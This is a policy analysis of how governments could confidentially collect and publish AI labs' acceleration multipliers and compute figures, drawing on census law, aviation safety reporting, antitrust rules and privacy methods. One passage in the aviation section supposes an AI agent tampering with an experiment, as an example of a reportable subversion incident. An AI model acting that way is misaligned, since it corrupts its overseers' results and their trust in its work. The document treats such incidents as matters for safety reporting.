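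CIPSEA addressed the problem in 2002 by letting other statistical agencies make a legally binding pledge of confidentiality, but it covers only data collected under that pledge. Wider secrecy also has a drawback, because officials can use individual answers to design better rules as well as to punish companies. When the EIA proposed making more of its data confidential, FTC staff (2001) objected that regulators and competition authorities might need plant-level figures to simulate the electricity network while the industry was moving to competition.

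Anderson and Seltzer doubt that statisticians could withstand sustained pressure, even with CIPSEA's legal protections. In their account, the executive branch and the courts have often been indifferent or hostile to statistical secrecy, while Congress has usually supported it once the dispute became public. That should worry a lab, because officials can settle such a dispute without the public learning of it.

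### Information silos and tax records

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) told agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" for finding waste, fraud and abuse. It also told them to withdraw guidance that hindered sharing, and it overrode earlier executive orders and some rules where they hindered it too. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot override CIPSEA or the Census law. But a pledge that existed only in an agency's policy would be much weaker than it was before March 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill from that December, would write the order into statute.

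In January 2026 the Census Bureau deleted a rule headed "Detrimental use of information" from its regulations on historical population records. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the deleted text merely repeated the statute. If so, the deletion didn't change the legal protection. Ordinary respondents may not realize this, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that about a quarter of the people the bureau surveyed in 2018 were already very or extremely concerned that agencies would share their census answers or use the answers against them. A lab's lawyers would read the statute, so a lab is probably less likely than a household to be alarmed by a deleted rule and more likely to notice a real loophole.

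The law that keeps tax records confidential has an exception that lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain information to officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax. Use of this exception has led to three lawsuits. In 2025 the IRS agreed to use it to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

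The courts have distinguished between the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to block the agreement, because the tax code lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a proper request. In September, the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used, which it found was probably illegal for two reasons. First, ICE was supposed to supply each person's address with its request, but the IRS didn't require one. For most of the matches, the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in place of a postal code. Second, the law limits disclosure to staff "personally and directly engaged" in a case, and the government had said that a single ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 results.

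A court in Massachusetts went further in February 2026 and barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at a hearing on the government's appeal in October, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

These were tax records rather than statistics, and neither CIPSEA nor the Census law has an exception of this kind. The case is a better guide to what might happen if Congress wrote an emergency exception into a new law on AI reporting. The IRS used an exception meant for individual investigations to process more than a million names at once, and it disclosed the addresses in the summer of 2025, months before any court intervened. If officials saw a lab's multiplier this way, they would still know it even if a judge later ruled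 the disclosure illegal.

Staff objections didn't prevent the sharing either. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026) reports that several senior IRS leaders left because of the agreement. Even a court order may not prevent sharing. An August 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office alleges that the health department violated a court order three times by giving data to ICE's parent department.

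### How aviation separates reports from punishment

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

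The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following May. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this would discourage them from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976.

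NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with their name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. It adds selected anonymised reports to a public database. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA can send an anonymised alert to whoever can fix it, but can't order them to do so.

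A reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report itself for discipline, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
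- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,800 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. There is no publicly known case of NASA exposing a reporter's identity, and NASA destroys the original reports, which leaves little to steal or subpoena.

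The industry's counterpart to ASRS, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has pooled airline data since 2007. Dozens of airlines contribute flight-recorder data and staff reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines them so that an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a competitor's record. FAA rules bar the agency from using flight-recorder data from approved airline programmes for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. ASIAS is closer than ASRS to what labs would need, since its contributors are competing companies and much of its data is measurements.

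Both systems are poorly suited to reports of an acceleration multiplier. The FAA can forgive an honest mistake, but labs speed up their research on purpose. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but there are only a handful of labs, so removing a lab's name from a filing would often not hide who sent it. The FAA can also agree not to use a report and still catch a dangerous pilot through inspectors and radar records. A government would usually have no comparable evidence about a lab.

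Accuracy is another problem. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA doesn't verify the reports. It doesn't need to, because a false alarm about a runway light is easy to check. But nobody could rely on an unverified multiplier. A multiplier is useful only as a measure of change, and ACSF (2026), a charter-flight safety foundation that runs a similar programme, says its data can show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much it has changed.

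The aviation model is a better fit for AI subversion incidents. An engineer who finds that an agent has tampered with an experiment is in a similar position to a pilot who has misread a clearance. Other labs could learn from the incident, and a promise not to punish honest reporters might lead people to report incidents they would otherwise keep quiet about. Labs would also have little reason to object that sharing the lesson would speed up their competitors' research.

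### Four designs for AI reporting

A government could collect the figures for statistics only, for regulation only, through two separate channels, or in a sealed filing that officials open when a stated threshold is crossed. The table shows how each option deals with the original dilemma.

| Design | Can officials act on one lab's figure? | Where would a lab be tempted to shade its answer? |
|---|---|---|
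| Statistics only | No | Hardly anywhere, if it trusts the pledge |
| Regulation only | Yes | Wherever a high figure could bring restrictions |
| Two channels | Only on the regulatory filing | In the regulatory filing |
| Sealed filing | Only above the threshold | Near the threshold |

A statistics-only survey would still let the government respond to the industry as a whole. If the average multiplier rose from 2 to 4, Congress could tighten the rules for every lab without knowing who had reported what. But an average can hide a single lab that is accelerating much faster than the others. If four labs report 1.5 and a fifth reports 5, the average is 2.2, which looks like only a moderate acceleration.

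Under a regulation-only design, officials would see the 5 if the lab reported it, but the lab might be able to avoid reporting it without lying. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9, so a lab that could choose its own method might find one that gives a reassuring figure. This design is better suited to figures that an auditor can check against bills and logs, such as the distribution of compute.

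In the sealed design, each lab would send its full figures to a custodian outside the regulator, who would hand over a filing only if, say, the multiplier exceeded 3. A lab at 1.5 would have little to fear from reporting accurately, but a lab at 3.1 would have a strong reason to report 2.9, so the figures would be least reliable near the threshold, where they matter most. The law could reduce the temptation by making the threshold trigger an inspection rather than an automatic halt. It could also have the custodian audit some filings at random, including ones well below the threshold, so that a lab reporting 2.9 would still risk an audit.

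Sealed filings can work if a court supervises them. In the tax case, the court required the IRS to give notice before disclosing more data, but let it file the notices under seal to protect criminal investigations. The appeals court called this a reasonable balance, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). A judge could confirm that a lab had crossed the threshold before any official read its filing. That would help prevent an agency from applying the exception too broadly, although it would add some delay in an emergency.

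No court could stop Congress from lowering the threshold later, and a new law can apply to answers collected before it passed, as the 1942 act did. Destroying filings after a fixed period, perhaps two years, would limit what a future government could open. It would also leave fewer years of data for spotting trends, unless the custodian kept the industry totals. The design would need a new statute in any case, because an emergency exception would break CIPSEA's pledge.

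Two channels would be easier to start. Statisticians could run a voluntary survey under CIPSEA, while a regulator used its own legal powers to ask for a shorter list of facts it might have to act on. The regulator would then face the FTC's old problem, because a lab could give the statisticians a frank figure and the regulator a lower one. The statisticians couldn't reveal which lab had done this, but if they could safely publish an average, the regulator could compare it with the average of its own filings. Suppose five labs averaged 2.4 in the survey and 1.8 in the filings, using the same definition for the same quarter. The regulator would know that at least one lab had understated its figure to the regulator or overstated it to the statisticians, and it could audit all five. Labs would soon realise this and might start giving both channels the lower number, so the comparison might work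 only once.

For that reason, the regulatory channel should probably rely on auditable records and prompt notice of serious incidents, and leave the multiplier to the survey. This is the most promising of the four designs for routine reporting, though it still gives no warning when the survey shows one lab pulling far ahead. A government that wanted such a warning would have to add something like the sealed filing and accept that labs would be somewhat less candid near the threshold.

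The two channels would also need a legal barrier between them, especially if they were in the same department. The Commerce Department already contains both the Census Bureau and CAISI. In the early 1900s, its predecessor housed the Census Bureau alongside the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies. By one official's recollection, the secretary ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to the investigators. The director refused, and the dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with the director.

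## What can be published when only a handful of labs report?

An agency that hears from only five labs can safely publish few exact figures, and hardly any about compute. CIPSEA and the Census law forbid it from revealing a company's answers, and readers can often work those out from a total. Secure multiparty computation lets labs calculate a joint total without showing anyone their inputs, but it doesn't solve this problem, because readers can still work out a lab's answers from the total.

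Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades in industries that a few companies dominate. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the US government's manual on disclosure avoidance (Statistical Policy Working Paper 22, revised in 2005), sets out the standard tests.

### When a total gives away its largest contributor

Suppose five labs report how much compute they use for research, in some common unit. Lab A reports 45, Lab B 40, Lab C 3, and Labs D and E 1 each, for a total of 90.

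The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors. A total from one or two labs reveals their answers, so the manual's tests rule out publishing any total with fewer than three contributors. A total from five labs passes easily, but a count doesn't measure how unequal the labs are.

A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest n respondents account for more than k percent of it. Lab A accounts for 50% of the 90, so the total would pass a limit of 75% for one respondent. Labs A and B together account for 94%, so it would fail a limit of 85% for two. The rule is easy to explain but measures the risk crudely. If Lab A had 82 and Lab B had 3, their combined share would still be 94%, but Lab B could estimate Lab A's figure about twice as precisely.

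The manual's preferred test is the p-percent rule, which tests that kind of estimate directly. Lab B can make the closest estimate. It subtracts its own 40 from the published total of 90 and learns that Lab A has at most 50. Lab B doesn't know exactly how much of that 50 belongs to Labs C, D and E, whose true total is 5. The manual assumes that Lab B can already guess this total to within 100%, so it knows the total is between 0 and 10. Its estimate of Lab A's figure is then wrong by at most 5 units, or 11% of the true figure of 45.

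The agency decides how close is too close. In symbols, where $T$ is the total and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two largest answers, it withholds the total if

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

If p is 15, the left side is 5 and the right side is 6.75, so the agency has to withhold the total of 90. If p is 10, the right side is 4.5, so the agency can publish the total. A total that passes this test for the largest respondent also protects all the smaller ones.

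The 100% assumption is generous for such a closely watched industry. A variant called the pq rule instead assumes that respondents can already estimate one another's answers to within q percent. If labs could guess each other's compute to within 50%, Lab B's error would shrink from 5 units to 2.5, and the total would fail the test even with p at 10. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent researchers estimate the distribution of compute from public sources. That would help the public, but each good estimate would also reduce how much the agency could safely publish.

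Labs might also pool their answers. If Labs B and C did, they could subtract their combined 43 from the total and learn that Lab A had at most 47, which is within 5% of the truth. The p-percent rule can allow for this by treating the colluders as one respondent, but no rule can protect a lab if all four of the others pool their answers. Pooling can also happen without collusion, because if Lab B bought Lab C, it would get Lab C's old filings.

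Agencies may say which rule they use, but under the manual, they should keep the value of p secret. If Lab B knew that p was 15 and saw that the agency had withheld the total, it would know that the three smallest labs together had less than 15% of Lab A's compute.

### Withholding one figure can mean withholding another

Now suppose that the agency wants to publish compute by activity. The table shows what it holds.

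| Lab | Research | Internal use of models | Serving customers | All compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 30 | 95 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 22 | 78 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 40 | 70 | 200 |

With p at 15, only the research total fails the test. But if the agency withholds that cell and publishes the other three totals, anyone can subtract 40 and 70 from 200 to get the missing 90. The agency therefore has to withhold a second cell, a step statisticians call complementary suppression.

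The obvious figure to withhold next is internal use, the smaller of the other two. A reader could then work out only that research and internal use add up to 130. That combined figure needs testing too, because the same labs contribute to both parts. Lab A accounts for 65 of the 130 and Lab B for 56, which leaves 9 for everyone else. The combined figure fails because 9 is less than 15% of Lab A's 65, which is 9.75.

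Withholding the customer total works. Research and customer compute add up to 160, of which Lab A has 75 and Lab B has 62. The remaining 23 is well over 15% of 75, so the agency can publish 40 for internal use and 200 overall, but it has to withhold a customer figure that was harmless on its own. According to the manual, combined figures are mainly a problem when the same respondents contribute to several cells, and in a survey of AI labs they would contribute to nearly all of them.

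Large surveys lose a lot of data to suppression. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a quarterly count of jobs and wages that covers more than 10 million workplaces. The bureau withholds over 60% of the count's 3.6 million cells, according to Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*. They also point out that suppression can fail after publication. If Pennsylvania released extra figures about its own businesses, readers could combine them with the federal tables and might uncover data about businesses in New York.

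An AI agency would face the same problem whenever a lab published something about itself. If Lab A announced its customer compute in a securities filing, for example, the blanks in the table would no longer give the intended protection. Publications by other governments could do similar damage, so the agency would have to check a federal count of subversion incidents against California's anonymised incident reports.

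### A second test, from antitrust law

Antitrust enforcers have their own reasons to worry about shared business data. Competitors who can see one another's costs or plans may stop competing without ever making an explicit deal. For years, American companies could look for guidance to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Enforcement Policy on Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information*. It was written for hospitals and doctors who took part in surveys of prices and wages, and it promised not to challenge a survey, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

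- A third party, such as a government agency or trade association, managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody who received the results could identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

The Justice Department withdrew this policy on 3 February 2023 (Amato, Baker and Kim, 2023, *Searching for Safe Harbor*). Doha Mekki, a senior official, had explained the department's reasoning in a speech the day before, summarised in McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. Mekki argued that having five contributors doesn't guarantee safety if together they control much of the market, that using a third party can make the harm worse, and that AI makes old data more valuable to competitors. All three objections apply fairly well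 to a survey of AI labs.

A newer benchmark comes from the meat industry. Agri Stats collected figures from the accounting systems of nearly all the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them back as detailed reports. The government sued, and the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) contains both the complaint and a proposed settlement from May 2026. For reports that cover at least half of US sales, the settlement would require at least three contributors to each statistic, none with more than 70% of the data. The research total of 90 does much better under these terms than under the withdrawn policy:

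| Condition | Withdrawn policy | Proposed Agri Stats settlement | Research total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least 5 | At least 3 | 5, so it passes both |
| Largest share | 25% | 70% | 50%, so it fails the first and passes the second |
| Age of data | Over 3 months | 45 days on average, or 90 days for production decisions | Depends on the publication date |

So a total could satisfy the Agri Stats terms and still fail the p-percent rule with p at 15. The terms are meant to stop companies from coordinating, not to keep one company's answer secret. An agency that had pledged confidentiality would need to meet the stricter statistical test.

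The case also shows how much competitors can learn from figures without names. The complaint calls the reports "loosely anonymized", and the department alleged that recipients could tell who had submitted the data, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Agri Stats Settlement Clarifies DOJ Views on Information Sharing* (2026). One report tracked the young hens that processors placed on breeding farms. These hens start laying about six months later, so the figures helped forecast how much chicken would reach the market. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that his company had no reason to expand, because Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". Figures on the compute a lab has reserved for a training run can similarly help competitors anticipate its next model.

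Even an average that doesn't reveal any one company's figure can change what companies do. The complaint alleges that Tyson measured the gap between its own chicken prices and the national average, told its sales staff to close it, and raised its average price for supermarket packs by over 20% in a little over two years. If an agency announced that labs were accelerating by a factor of 2.4 on average, a lab at 1.5 would learn that it was falling behind and might well respond by speeding up.

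Antitrust law is unlikely to forbid a compulsory government survey, because the survey is not an agreement between competitors. The law matters more if labs exchange figures among themselves or through a body they set up, and current guidance on such exchanges is thin. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and took comments on a replacement until April 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on it in July. One proposal, in the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, is a new safety zone with a minimum number of companies, a maximum share for any one of them, or both.

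Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favoured such letters over a special exemption for safety cooperation. They were considering agreements between labs to slow down, and a plan to share only old averages should have a better chance of approval than those.

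### Averages and newcomers

Averages of acceleration multipliers are safer to publish than totals of compute, because a small lab's multiplier can be as large as a big lab's. Suppose Labs A to E report 2.4, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 and 2.2, which add up to 10 and average 2.0. If Lab B subtracts its own 2.1 from the total, the other four multipliers are still mixed together, and the average easily passes the p-percent test.

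This works only if the agency counts each lab equally. If it weighted the multipliers by research compute, Labs A and B would get 94% of the weight.

A published average can reveal one lab's answer when the group changes. Suppose Lab F joins a survey of five labs and the average rises from 2.0 to 2.25. The six answers add up to 13.5, and the original five added up to 10. If those five labs' answers haven't changed, Lab F's multiplier is 3.5.

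In practice, the other labs' figures would also have changed a little. If the average of the original five had risen to 2.1, their sum would be 10.5 and Lab F's figure would be 3.0. Each 0.1 of uncertainty about the five labs' average becomes 0.5 of uncertainty about Lab F's figure. This gives Lab F some protection, but less than it seems, because each of the five knows how much its own figure changed and may have a fair idea about the rest.

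The same subtraction works when a lab leaves, or when the agency publishes one average for all labs and another for all but one. A correction can have the same effect. If Lab D corrects its filing and the agency's revised average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, one lab's multiplier must have gone up by 0.5.

An agency can prevent most of this by fixing the group in advance. It could keep publishing the average of the original five and add newcomers only in batches of three or more, because in a batch of two, each newcomer could work out the other's figure. But there are so few frontier labs that the agency might wait years for a third newcomer, and the labs it left out could be the ones accelerating fastest.

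### Adding noise to each answer

An agency can publish slightly wrong figures instead of withholding them. In *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data*, Evans, Zayatz and Slanta (1998) proposed multiplying each company's answers by a secret random factor before adding them up. If the agency wants about 10% noise, it picks each factor from close to 1.1 or close to 0.9, with equal probability. The errors average out over many companies. When one company dominates a total, its noise stays in the total and hides its true answer.

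Each company keeps the same factor in every table, so the tables are consistent and the agency doesn't have to plan which cells to blank. Evans and colleagues tested this on the Census Bureau's survey of corporate research spending, running 1,000 simulations of a table with 77 non-zero cells. The 11 cells that the bureau would have blanked as too revealing changed by 11% on average. The 12 that it would have blanked only to protect others changed by less than 3%, so it could have published them with reasonable accuracy.

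Five labs are too few for the errors to cancel reliably. If noise raised Lab A's and Lab B's figures by 10% each, the research total would rise from 90 to about 98.5. If it raised Lab A's by 10% and lowered Lab B's by 10%, the agency would publish 90.5, almost the true total. Lab B could then subtract its true 40, allow 5 for the small labs, and estimate Lab A at 45.5, when the truth is 45. Lab B wouldn't know that it was so close. But if it knew that all the noise was 10%, it could narrow Lab A's figure to four values, about 38, 45, 46 or 55, depending on whether noise had raised or lowered each of the two labs' figures.

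A more serious problem for this subject is that multiplying a lab's figures by a constant factor doesn't hide their growth rate. If Lab A's compute doubles from 45 to 90 and its factor is 1.11 both times, its noisy figures are 49.95 and 99.9, which still show an exact doubling. Evans and colleagues left the effect on trends for further research. The agency could draw new factors every quarter, but then Lab A's doubling might look like anything from a 1.6-fold to a 2.5-fold increase.

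An agency could instead add the noise to the multipliers themselves. The average of 2.0 would then come out between 1.8 and 2.2, and usually within 0.1 of the truth, which is accurate enough to be useful. But this wouldn't protect a newcomer very well. If the other labs' answers and factors stayed the same, a reader who did the subtraction for Lab F would get 3.15 or 3.85 instead of 3.5. Both are within 10% of the true figure, which is too close for an agency that set p at 15.

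The method has also worked poorly on a larger scale. According to Webb and colleagues, the Bureau of Labor Statistics can't use it for the jobs and wages data because it gives small workplaces too little protection and distorts the high-level totals.

### Differential privacy

All these methods depend on guessing what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much any one respondent's data can change what the agency publishes, even if the attacker knows everyone else's answers. Take two sets of filings, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in only one lab's answer. A publishing method $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results $S$,

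$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 1, changing one lab's answer can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

Suppose that the agency wants to publish the average of the five multipliers and assumes that each lies between 1 and 5. If one lab went from 1 to 5, the average would move by 4/5, or 0.8. The standard method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation is

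$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{\text{largest change one lab can cause}}{\varepsilon} = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.8}{1} \approx 1.1$$

That hides the true level of acceleration. If the true average were 2.0, there would be about a 14% chance of publishing a number above 3, which would look like an emergency, and the same chance of publishing one below 1, which would wrongly suggest that progress had slowed.

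With more respondents, the average would need much less noise, because each respondent would have less influence on it. Repeated releases weaken the protection, because a reader can average them to remove some of the noise. The simplest way to prevent this is to divide one ε among all the releases. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise for a single release and for each of four quarterly releases that share ε = 1.

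| Respondents | One release | Each of four releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.13 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

(Versions that use bell-shaped noise lose less over time. Four releases need about twice the noise of one, instead of four times.)

With 100 labs, an annual average would be very accurate. With five, the agency would have to raise ε to about 11 to bring the noise down to 0.1. That would raise the limit on how much one lab's answer could increase the probability of a given result from a factor of 2.7 to roughly 80,000. The agency could also halve the noise by assuming that every multiplier lies between 1 and 3, but it would then have to record a lab at 5 as a 3, which would hide the case that a government most wants to know about.

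Webb and colleagues argue that ordinary differential privacy suits data about people better than data about businesses. An agency can blur the outliers in a survey of people, but in business data the outliers are the big companies that matter most to the result. Their alternative lets an agency choose how much uncertainty to guarantee around each answer and vary that amount by company size.

A simplified version looks more promising for labs. If the agency promises to hide only differences of up to 0.5 in a lab's multiplier, such as between 2.0 and 2.5, a difference of that size moves the five-lab average by only 0.1. With ε still at 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the published average would usually be within 0.3 of the truth. But large differences get much weaker protection. Four labs that pooled their answers could estimate the fifth's multiplier with a typical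 error of about 0.7, small enough to distinguish a multiplier of 5 from one of 1.5. If the agency published every quarter and the multipliers barely changed, they could halve that error within a year.

### What an agency could still publish

Agencies can add this weaker kind of noise. Those that don't want to publish deliberately wrong numbers have a few other options, but each reveals some confidential information.

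**Broad bands** are the simplest option. The agency could say that the average multiplier was between 1.5 and 2.5. Four colluding labs whose multipliers added up to 7.8 would then know only that the fifth lab's was at most 4.7. If Lab F joined and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.25, the published band wouldn't change. Readers would learn more if the average crossed into the next band, since it would probably then be close to 2.5. The main drawback is that bands would hide a rise from 1.6 to 2.4, which would mean that progress had become 50% faster. Bands would also undermine the comparison between a confidential survey and a regulator's own filings, because averages of 2.4 and 1.8 fall in the same band, whereas noise of 0.14 would usually leave that gap visible.

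**Delay** makes a figure less valuable to competitors but no harder to work out. Lab B could still calculate Lab A's compute from last year's total, but the model trained with that compute might already be on sale. Three months, as in the withdrawn antitrust policy, is probably too short for compute, because labs plan large training runs months ahead. A delay long enough to protect the labs also makes the figures less useful as a warning, especially when progress is fast.

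**Indices** compare each lab with its own past. The agency sets every lab's research compute in a base year to 100 and publishes the average of the later values. Suppose that Lab A's compute goes from 45 to 90, Lab B's from 40 to 60, Lab C's from 3 to 6 and Lab D's from 1 to 3, while Lab E's stays at 1. Their indices are 200, 150, 200, 300 and 100, with an average of 190. The average doesn't reveal any lab's size, and it passes the p-percent test that the total of 90 failed. It still reveals something about growth, and anyone who learned one lab's index and base-year compute could calculate its current compute. The average can also mislead, because it suggests 90% growth when total compute grew by 78%. Lab D's extra 2 units raise the average by 40 points, while Lab A's extra 45 raise it by only 20.

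**A threshold statement** would reveal only that at least one lab's multiplier had passed a stated level, such as 3. Of these options, it is the best at detecting a single lab pulling away from the rest, which an average can hide. It is also the easiest to trace to a particular lab. Every lab below 3 would know that the statement was about another lab, and public benchmark scores might leave only one plausible candidate. If the threshold were slightly below 2, most readers would think of Anthropic, because METR has already published its estimate. A quarter without a statement would also reveal that all the labs were at 3 or below.

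Investors would try to guess the lab's name within minutes, and a wrong guess could hurt a company that had done nothing unusual. The agency could protect the first lab much better by waiting until at least two labs had passed the threshold. But the public warning might then come several quarters late, or never if only one lab was accelerating that fast.

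## Can a government learn the figures without holding the raw data?

A government can learn some of the figures without holding the raw data. Massachusetts already collects employers' pay data using secure multiparty computation, on a platform that shows officials only aggregates, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. A government could also read a lab's records on the lab's premises, or rely on an outside evaluator to read them.

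These arrangements protect the labs' answers, though a published total can still reveal them. Neither a hacker nor a later government can get the answers from an agency that never held them. If the Census Bureau had held only totals in 1942, officials would have had to ask the companies again.

### How three labs can add up secret numbers

Suppose Labs A, B and C have acceleration multipliers of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8. To avoid decimals, they write these as 24, 21 and 18. They agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 124 counts as 24.

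1. Each lab splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third to make the sum come out right. Lab A picks 71 and 38, so its third share is 15, because 71 + 38 + 15 = 124.
2. Each lab keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the others.
3. Each lab adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

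| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares from A | 71 | 38 | 15 | 24 |
| Shares from B | 9 | 64 | 48 | 21 |
| Shares from C | 80 | 30 | 8 | 18 |
| Announced | 60 | 32 | 71 | 63 |

The total is 6.3, so the average multiplier is 2.1. Lab B received only the number 38 from Lab A, and it would have been just as likely to receive 38 if Lab A's multiplier had been 1.1 or 5. (A real system would use a much larger limit than 100, so that the true total could never exceed it.)

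The cryptography can't stop Labs B and C from subtracting their own 21 and 18 from 63 to get Lab A's 24.

Similar methods can handle more complicated calculations. Labs could run the p-percent test on their hidden answers and release a total only if it passed, or count how many multipliers were above 3 without revealing which labs reported them.

### Boston's payrolls and the banks' loans

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the city's mayor set up in 2014, wanted to measure pay gaps from employers' real payrolls. At first, no outside organisation would risk holding the raw data. Boston University instead built a system that Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. An employer's web browser adds a random number to each figure and sends the disguised figure to the university.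 The browser also encrypts the random number so that only the council can read it. The university adds up the disguised figures, and the council subtracts the total of the random numbers. Neither can see an employer's payroll unless they break their promise not to collude.

In 2017 the system covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and the overall gender gap was wider than federal statisticians had estimated. The council was still using the method in 2023, when it reported a 30% fall in the gap, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023).

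Banks are more like AI labs, since there are few large ones and they guard their positions closely. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed that banks jointly calculate figures such as the industry's total borrowing, to give regulators earlier warning of a crisis. Every pair of banks swaps random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its secret figure and subtracts the ones it gave, so the random numbers cancel when the banks' results are added together. The paper demonstrates the method on public data about property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo.

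Bank supervisors don't appear to have adopted the idea, perhaps because they can already demand to see a bank's books. Lo later worked on an MIT system called SCRAM that six large companies used to pool data about cyberattacks.

### What the cryptography can't check

A lab could submit false figures. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with banks, and say regulators would still need random inspections and severe penalties. They also argue that secrecy removes the main reason to lie, because a bank gains nothing by hiding a figure that nobody will see.

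That argument is weaker for AI labs. A high industry average could bring restrictions on every lab, so each has a reason to underreport. In the earlier case, four labs at 1.5 and a fifth at 5 average 2.2. If the fifth entered 2 instead, the average would be 1.6, and an alarming quarter would look ordinary. The lab would risk little damage to its reputation, because nobody could tell that any lab had lied, let alone which one.

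Honest mistakes are a problem too. A statistician who receives a strange answer on an ordinary form can phone the company, but here the statistician never sees individual answers. Lapets and colleagues say that recovering from a wrong entry is often impossible. In March 2018, nine companies used a version of the system to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one company's figure was too large for the software, which accepted nothing above about 4.3 billion. The team recovered, but the error happened even though they had spent a lot of time training participants. One bad entry may do little harm to an average across 114 employers, but it could ruin an average across five labs.

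### Reading the records without taking a copy

Another approach is to let people see the real records but control what they take away. The US Census Bureau does this for approved researchers in secure data centres, where staff check the results before anyone can take them out. This protects companies from a careless researcher, but not from a breach of the bureau itself, which still holds the data.

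Officials could instead examine the records in a reading room at the lab, while the data stays on the lab's computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest borrowing from company mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. They also suggest using monitored devices and splitting each audit so that no single auditor sees everything.

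Secure enclaves are parts of a computer that process data without letting even the computer's operator read it. They could one day replace some visits. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that uses them to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

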